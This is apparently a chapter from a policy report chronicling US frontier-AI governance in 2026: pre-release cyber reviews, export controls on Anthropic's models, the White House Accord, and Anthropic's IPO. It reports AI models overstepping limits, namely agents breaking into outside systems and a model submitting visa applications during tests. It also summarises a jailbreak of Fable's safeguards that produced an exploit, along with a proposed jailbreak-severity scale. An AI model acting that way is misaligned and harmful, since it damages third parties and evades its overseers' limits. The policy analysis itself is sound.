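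In May the White House tried to get chief executives to a signing ceremony, then shelved the draft order. Your AI Reference (2026), citing the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes this to concern that the draft would make the United States less competitive with China. Some industry officials had pushed to cut the draft's 90-day period to 14 days, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

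The companies had a practical objection as well as a commercial one. According to a tracker cited by R&D World, the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases was 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A 90-day review would have fitted between releases in 2023, but by 2026 a lab might have had its next model ready before officials had finished reviewing the last one. Rapid releases are also one reason to want a review, even though they leave officials less time to carry it out.

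Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order Trump signed on 2 June, sets out how the review works. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must develop a classified benchmark for cyber capability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The public cannot see this threshold. The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it after consulting other officials, including the president's science adviser. The order does not define covered models in any other way, such as by computing power or a list of abilities.

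Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days end when the first outside partner gets the model, which may be well before the public does. If a lab let partners use a covered model for two months before general release, officials could have access three months before the public.

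The review covers only cyber capability, so a model unusually good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify. R&D World adds that cheap models with published weights, and small specialised ones, also fall below the threshold for now. Much of the rest of the order is about defence. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

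Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI" before the May draft, according to Tech Policy Press. The outlet says that the order explicitly forbids this, but the order states only that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Section 5 preserves departments' powers under other laws, including any power to require a licence, and the Commerce Department used such a power ten days later.

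The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but considers it the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. In the order's opening, the administration credits American industry for the country's lead and refuses to stifle it with burdensome regulation. The White House also unveiled a national-security memorandum that week, which, according to R&D World, begins by calling AI "among the most transformative technologies to national security" in American history. The administration was evidently using the commercial and national-security framings at once, and neither opening explains which should prevail when they conflict.

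### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for having the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. The order also has no public criteria for "trusted partners", although that status brings early access to the most capable models and could be worth a great deal to a company whose competitors lack it.

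The federation wants the Pentagon to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models independently. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The Commerce Department's standards institute would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The federation admits that an extra assessor would add time and expense, but says the centres already have the staff and secure facilities.

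These centres take no money from the developers whose models they would assess, so they would probably be independent of the labs. They would be less independent of the government, because they already work under contract to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They could catch a technical error in the benchmark, but they might be reluctant to say that the NSA had set the wrong threshold.

Tech Policy Press compares the order with the rules for drugs, vehicles and environmental permits, which involve some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually examine. The comparison is imperfect because publishing a test of hacking ability might help hackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. That is a reason to classify the test, but not to classify the number of models reviewed or the grounds on which a company can appeal.

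### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disappeared

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official, quoted by Axios, who said the administration had already tried and failed to get the company to pause the release.

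American users also lost access, although the order did not apply to them. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the only way to be sure of complying was to disable both models for everyone.

Anthropic says the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic is right, the department was denying foreigners a capability that Moonshot,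 a Chinese company, already offered.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a strong interest in the result. It says CAISI also tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but this too is the company's account. Officials may also have worried less about the particular vulnerabilities than about what else a bypass might unlock, since the underlying model was Mythos. Anthropic thinks perfect resistance to such "jailbreaks" is probably impossible and that someone will eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But it argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly every new frontier model.

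Anthropic said that the government should have the power to block a release, but under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

### Is using a model an export?

The department relied on export control law. Its letter was an "is informed" notice, a confidential notice that a particular company now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions cited in the letter. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality and did not specify the models' military-intelligence use. The second lets the government impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

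It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". But people who use Fable receive only its answers, not its weights or source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release.

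The department could reply that distillation lets users copy a model's abilities through its answers. The essay compares this to reverse engineering, in which programmers can, with effort, work back from a finished program to something like its source code. The rules on deemed exports still exempt finished programs. The comparison is less persuasive if distillation works on the scale that Anthropic alleges in its complaints about Chinese labs, so those complaints help the government's argument for controlling Anthropic.

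Adding model weights to the list of controlled items might have provided a clearer legal basis. The Biden administration's diffusion rule would have created a category for them, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his main complaint, that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later.

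### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic negotiated for 18 days. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also rejects more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He did not say what had been wrong with the model or how such alignment would be measured.

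The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also agreed to assign staff to work beside government evaluators, warn officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and contribute computing power to government testing. The company says some of these commitments continued existing work. They closely match what the June order had asked companies to do voluntarily, and Anthropic made them while the government was blocking its best products.

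The episode also showed that nobody had an agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Anthropic proposed a scale based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily can others find it?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same things. A common scale would give officials an option between ignoring a report and shutting down a model. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government uses blunt tools because it has no trusted process for evaluating models and no proportionate remedies. But the companies drafting the scale, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have a commercial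 interest in where the serious category begins.

### OpenAI's turn

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. That is hard to reconcile with the official's claim about Anthropic, unless officials approached Anthropic only after it had launched its model. A source told Axios that the request was made because of GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

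OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a preview for a small group. Accounts of the government's role in choosing the group differ. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that customers had to get government clearance first. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026), OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The public could not tell whether officials could change the list of partners or only received it.

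After tests by CAISI, OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

This may be legally true, since nobody has pointed to a rule that would have stopped OpenAI from releasing the model in June. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models after reportedly refusing a request to pause. A company in that position has a strong reason to agree to whatever officials ask, even if they make no threat. Altman told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". Agreeing delayed the general release by about two weeks, which did OpenAI less harm than Anthropic had suffered for defying the government.

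### The undisclosed framework of August

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and the White House said they had met the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August officials met representatives of Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to discuss the tests. According to Khaleej Times (2026), in *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing*, the public did not know what the tests measured, how officials would report the results or whether they would publish anything. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, called the outcome "secret safety measures" and reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc"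 approach.

The secrecy was more awkward because OpenAI had recently disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic had said that its models broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A review before release would not necessarily have prevented either, because the models did the damage while the labs were testing them. The order lets a developer ask about a model under development, but it ties the government's period of access to the planned release date. A model that can escape from a test may be dangerous before anyone has set that date.

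Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump advisers* (2026) reported that five Democratic senators objected to "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" and asked Trump to work with Congress on a law that would make testing permanent. They argued that unpredictable treatment of American models would make Chinese ones look cheaper and easier to deploy. The White House had reportedly shelved the 90-day draft because of competition with China, which the senators now cited as a reason to pass a testing law. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep the tests classified but publish a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know whether the review applies to them.

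OpenAI asked the White House to put the Commerce Department's specialists at the centre of any testing. Companies may find CAISI, a civilian body within the department, easier to work with than an intelligence agency. It is unclear how independent CAISI will remain. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

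### The cryptography warning of 2 December

By the end of the year, the labs were also reporting their models' discoveries to the government. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had told the government about findings that affect the security of some encryption already in use. Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and military communications by relying on mathematical problems that would take impractically long to solve, so an AI system that found a shortcut could make some of it unsafe.

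The joint statement said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate statement the same day, the NSA called this threat, alongside existing concerns about quantum computers, "significant" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). The agency urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

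The two statements are compatible. The first is about whether attackers can break widely used encryption now. The NSA was mainly addressing people who may need to keep secrets for decades, and it warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A military plan that must stay secret until 2046 is at risk if someone copies the encrypted file today and can decrypt it in ten years.

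Neither statement named the companies or the affected algorithms. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them, as Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds*. The cryptography developer Filippo Valsorda said such a statement from the NSA was "not business as usual". Joseph Hall of Quantum Secure Encryption, a company that might profit from alarm, said the government was not claiming that anything was broken.

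Many readers could have confused this warning with research that Anthropic had published two days earlier, on 30 November. Unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical way to attack the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. These standards rely on the difficulty of problems such as finding the shortest distance between points in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Outside cryptographers found that the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical, according to *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026). Anthropic said that the result did not affect today's security in practice but lowered the company's long-term confidence in this kind of lattice.

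A US official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery. Matishak and Martin found the agencies' statements unclear on this point, but the guidance fits the official's account. It left the lattice-based standards unchanged and told operators to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, which would be strange advice if the NSA's main worry were a weakness in lattices.

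### Who decided what the public could know?

In June the public learned of the export restrictions mainly because Anthropic announced them. The notice was confidential, but Anthropic published its own account the day the notice arrived, and Bloomberg published the letter itself four days later. A company that depended more on the government's goodwill might well have said only that the models were unavailable, and its customers might have taken the shutdown for a technical fault.

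In December the companies chose to tell the government privately, and the agencies decided how much to publish. Some delay has good precedent, since security researchers who find a software flaw normally tell its maker first and publish the details once users can install a patch. But a patch may take weeks, whereas replacing encryption takes years. In June, Trump ordered federal agencies to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography by 2035. If the government kept the discoveries secret until then, outsiders would have to wait nine years to check officials' claims about how serious the threat was.

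Anthropic gave the results of its lattice research to outside cryptographers as well as the government, and then published them. The cryptographers could therefore tell the public that the attack was impractical. Nobody outside the government and the companies can make a similar public assessment of the discoveries behind the NSA's warning.

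## The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force, 2026

Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The June review was not designed to cover such incidents. They increased concern about AI safety and led to more calls for regulation.

### Calls for a slower pace

Some of the pressure on the White House came from inside the industry. In July, employees circulated a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately because it could do so alone, whereas the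 second requires its competitors to take part and the third requires China's cooperation.

The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right". Neither reply committed a company to slower training or releases. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company that delays a model by itself, as Meta did, risks losing customers to competitors that don't.

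Supporters of slowing down argue that researchers need time to understand and control systems that may soon help to build their successors, while opponents usually cite China. *Who is Jay Clayton?* in the Financial Express reports that the administration said excessive regulation could make the United States less competitive against China, and quotes Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as saying that "the risk of not being first is high."

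Both arguments can be about national security, because a state has reason to fear both a model that nobody controls and a rival with a better one. They differ on how much the United States can slow down without losing its lead. If American labs are a year ahead, they can use some of that year for testing. But if they are a few months ahead, as DeepSeek's quick imitation of OpenAI's o1 suggests, they could lose the lead in a slowdown that China does not join. Amodei's support for strict chip controls fits his essay, because controls that held China back would make an American slowdown less risky. A slowdown would also hurt Anthropic less than a company that was still trying to catch up.

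Coordination also poses a legal problem, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be protecting the public, their profits or both. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the labs' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

### The Accord, clause by clause

On 29 September Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the accord's formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Amodei, Musk for xAI, and co-founder Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which run many of the data centres the labs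 use, are not on the list.

The Accord's four commitments concern how each company checks its own models, and the Accord does not mention pace. This may explain how Zuckerberg could sign it and call it "a significant positive step". The wording below comes from *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which reproduces most of the text and was published by The Western Journal, a conservative outlet.

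First, each company will "implement robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do, and how well their aims match its own, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which closely matches the summer's incidents. The clause covers training as well as deployment, so it applies during the period that the June review misses. But each company decides what counts as robust, and the clause does not commit companies to stop training when the controls detect something dangerous.

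Second, the company will "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and that problems get fixed. The Accord does not specify the team's powers, including whether it could halt a training run or only write to the chief executive.

The third commitment is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is narrower than assessing whether the model is safe, because a company with weak controls could pass as long as they worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the document neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two companies' results may not be comparable.

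Under the fourth, an independent board committee will receive reports from the internal team and the auditor and make sure the company acts on their findings. How much a committee can do depends on who controls the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

The signatories also promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They say that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but that they will carry them out whether or not the law requires it. The Accord contains no penalty for breaking these promises. None of the four commitments requires a company to tell the government or the public what its auditor found. Trump called the document "morally binding" and described the approach as "self-policing".

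The design resembles the way large companies check their accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron fraud, managers of listed companies must assess their financial controls, outside auditors test those controls at the larger firms, and a committee of independent directors oversees the auditors. But the act also makes it a crime for a chief executive to knowingly certify false accounts, and it created a board to inspect the auditors. Financial auditors also work from shared accounting rules. The signatories have copied the structure without the law that makes financial auditors credible.

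The promises could still have legal consequences. Federal law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against companies that deceive consumers, so a lab that advertised audits it never held might face a complaint. The commission would have to be willing to bring a case, and the AI Action Plan did not encourage it to do so.

Crowell & Moring compares the Accord with the voluntary safety commitments that President Biden obtained from similar companies in July and September 2023. The firm sees the Accord as a move away from the June order and towards lighter regulation. Vice President JD Vance praised the preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Some states have gone further. California set up a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois law requires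 safety audits.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

On the day of the Accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It directs departments to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). The White House says the new term better captures the technology's promise.

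The order's legal effect is small. According to Crowell & Moring, it applies only as far as the law permits, leaves existing regulations and contracts alone, and cannot change the statutory definition of artificial intelligence. Officials had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" for Congress to consider. In a poll the firm cites, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

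The larger effect is on what official statements mean. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks used "superintelligence" for systems far above human ability, and their arguments about war and sabotage depend on that meaning. In federal documents the same term, written as two words, can now describe a chatbot that helps people find government services, like the one a second order signed that day called for on America.gov.

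When Trump says that America must "lead the World in Super Intelligence", he might be declaring a race to build a decisive weapon or saying that American software should sell well. A foreign government that takes the phrase in the older sense could mistake a new name for a threat. The new US-China dialogue on AI could help clear up this confusion.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days after signing the Accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee to coordinate federal policy. Clayton chairs it, with three vice chairs. They are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency. Vance and Hegseth are members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. So is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter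 (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

Two of the vice chairs had previous dealings with the industry. Michael negotiated with Anthropic on the Pentagon's behalf during their dispute. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reports that Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which he had helped build since 2009. The firm has funded campaigns against AI regulation.

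The White House did not publish details of the Force's powers when Trump announced it, but the *Wall Street Journal* and *Politico* obtained its charter. According to their reports, relayed in UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, the Force must examine risks to the water supply, finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, as well as biological threats. It is to work with the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FTC on recommendations for changing the law. These could include requiring labs to report security breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government, perhaps through automated alerts. The final report, which goes to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of overregulation.

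Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force formally adopted the charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started the 120-day period for the report. Counting from that day, the report is due on 12 February 2027. The members also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

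The Force has three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael runs the one that handles reporting and response, Kupor has critical infrastructure, and Ferguson is in charge of law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a separate working group on the Accord. Clayton said that Sacks, who had resisted mandatory rules in the spring, would lead a risk study. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account that the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

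By then the Force had taken what it called its first "action". An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The Force's leaders responded by warning all "SI companies" that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". They had not yet set up a system for companies to notify them, which Michael's committee was to design.

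### An intelligence chief in charge

The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the country's intelligence agencies and advises the president on what they learn. As DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, Clayton now also leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Trump could have given that job to the commerce secretary, whose department already tests frontier models. His choice of Clayton suggests that he sees AI at least partly as an intelligence matter.

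The choice also has practical consequences. The NSA, an intelligence agency, already decides which models the June review covers. If reports of breaches and jailbreaks go to a body led by the intelligence agencies' coordinator, officials will find it easy to combine them with secret information about foreign hackers and to classify the result. A company that warned the government about a dangerous jailbreak might then be unable to learn whether other labs had found the same one.

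Clayton's career supports a different interpretation, however. He spent more than two decades at a corporate law firm and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, from 2017 to 2020. He became intelligence director only in August 2026. According to Hindustan Times, he expects AI governance to develop through dialogue and cites the risk-management models that the SEC and the Federal Reserve use. The Accord's auditors and board committees would be familiar to a former SEC chair. Trump may have chosen Clayton as much for his experience with companies as for his current office.

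The Force's resources and powers are better evidence of its role than its chairman's title. The administration has disclosed no budget for it, and neither Trump's announcement nor the reported charter gives it power to license a model, fine a company or stop a release. It will not do AI research, and its charter lasts only 120 days.

But the Force's members have considerable power in their other jobs. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Ferguson runs the FTC, which was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, as an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Hegseth can exclude a supplier from military systems. When these officials tell a company that they will not tolerate delay, it has reason to take them seriously, even though the Force itself cannot punish it. OpenAI had responded to similar informal pressure when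 it restricted GPT-5.6 in June.

The arrangement also has a weakness for the government, because officials can't be sure that a threat will work. A company that ignores the Force might face an export restriction, an FTC case or nothing at all, depending on which official takes an interest. The same uncertainty makes it hard for labs to plan.

### Deadlines, Congress and the midterms

On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of the six signatories and agreed on dates. According to CNA's (2026) summary of the White House statement, by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committees meet to review compliance.

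The dates make the Accord easier to check, because after 31 December anyone can ask a company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), says the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement but still calls it nonbinding.

Oddly, the companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards exist, so the auditors will be agreeing to assess controls that nobody has finished defining. This order might help if the auditors influence the standards, but the companies that pay the auditors will decide the final standards. CNA lists no deadline for completing an audit, so a company could meet every listed deadline and still have no audit findings to show the board.

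Members of Congress mostly complained that the administration was acting without them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the Force was no substitute for a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, questioned whether it would produce real protections or just good publicity. According to UA.News, *Politico* reported that the administration announced its plans without first telling several influential Republican senators, whose support a law would need.

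Crowell & Moring says the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, includes many of the Accord's principles, among them internal risk management and evaluation by independent third parties. A statute would be more durable than the Accord, because a later president or a company can drop the Accord, but only Congress or a court can remove a law. Other proposals would go beyond audits and place government inspectors inside the labs.

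The midterm elections of 3 November mainly affect the timetable for legislation, because neither the Accord nor the Force depends on a vote in Congress. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress takes over on 3 January 2027, so the FRONTIER Act would have to start again. The Force's report is due about six weeks later. If Clayton recommends a law requiring labs to report breaches, he will have to persuade newly elected members as well as the senators whom the White House did not consult in October. By then the companies will have written their minimum standards, which could become the starting point for any bill.

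### The five tests

The companies pay for nearly everything under the Accord, including the auditors. Taxpayers pay for the officials' time and any studies the officials commission. Ownership does not change, since neither the Accord nor the Force gives the state any claim to model weights.

Management still decides whether to release a model. A board committee could object to a launch, but it is part of the company, and the Accord does not require its approval. In this respect, the Accord is even weaker than the voluntary review in the June order. The government's real influence still comes from other laws, such as the export rules that Commerce used against Fable 5.

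The biggest change is in who may know the details. Auditors and directors should learn more about what happens inside the labs, and Michael's reporting system could give officials early warning of failures that companies once kept to themselves. The public may learn very little, because the Accord does not require publication and an intelligence chief leads the body that receives the warnings.

The Accord leaves liability with the companies and does not give them the legal protection that OpenAI requested in 2025. An audit could even make a lab easier to sue. If the auditor reports a faulty control and the company does not fix it, a court may treat the report as proof that the company knew about the danger.

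By these tests, the state supervises the companies lightly, if at all. The companies have promised to supervise themselves, and the officials watching them can use only the powers they already had.

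## Anthropic's prospectus and the proposals for a public stake

Anthropic faces no penalty for breaking the promises it made in the Accord. Its share prospectus carries more legal risk because, under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of newly issued shares can sue the company, its directors and its bankers over a materially false statement or important omission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, almost five months after the company sent regulators a confidential draft.

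The legal duty makes the figures in a prospectus more reliable than those in a speech or a policy submission. It does less to make the warnings reliable. Investors can't easily sue over a danger the company told them about, so lawyers include every danger they can think of. The newmoney headline *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* puts the whole document at 240,000 words, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, counts 69,800 on risk. A warning in the risk section means that someone thought the danger plausible and costly, but not necessarily that management expects it.

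### Revenue, losses and promises to pay

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and more than three times as much in the first half of 2026. An amended filing on 2 November added third-quarter results, which showed revenue slightly above the $16.8 billion figure Anthropic had given prospective investors. The first-half figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and the later ones from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

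| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.69 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Net loss | $80.75 billion | $23.29 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments at the end | $131.7 billion | $131.8 billion |

Of Anthropic's first-half net loss, $72.4 billion, or about 90%, involved no spending. The company had raised money partly through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $100 and the shares it can claim rise in value to $300, the company owes something worth $300 and records a $200 loss without paying anyone. Anthropic's reported loss was so large because investors had come to think the company was worth much more. The operating loss makes up part of the rest, and the remaining $7.7 billion or so must come from other items outside the company's daily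 business.

Thezvi judged Anthropic profitable by the measures he cared about most, noting that it had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion. He wrote before the amended filing, which showed that an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter had turned into a loss in the third. Both results are small next to the revenue, so the company roughly breaks even on its operations at this stage.

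Anthropic's larger financial risk is its purchase commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* reports at least $265.6 billion for computing and infrastructure, but that counts only fixed or guaranteed payments up to June 2030. The Tech Portal, citing the amended filing, reports about $895.4 billion for all purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would need 13 years of revenue to pay that.

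About $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the same rate, so Anthropic has to keep growing or spend its investors' money. The suppliers include Google, at $111 billion, Amazon, at no less than $110 billion over ten years, and SpaceX. According to terms quoted by Hindustan Times, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which it expected in December 2026. Google and SpaceX also compete with Anthropic, so two of its rivals earn money as long as it stays in business.

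### The share sale

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 range it had set eight days earlier. The company and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. A separate private sale to six technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, raised another $26 billion.

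At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares that employees and others have a right to receive. Trading opened on the Nasdaq the next day at $111.50, which raised the larger figure to around $2 trillion, but the price later fell part of the way back. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) had reported in October that some investors cut their estimates from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after seeing the company's finances.

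The buyers got almost no say in how Anthropic operates. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the ordinary vote, however many other shares exist. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic says they are meant to bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which legally requires its directors to balance shareholders' profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

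### Whose demands shape Claude?

Government agencies account for less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, which would be at most $163 million for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's monthly bill for computing from SpaceX alone will be 19 times that amount.

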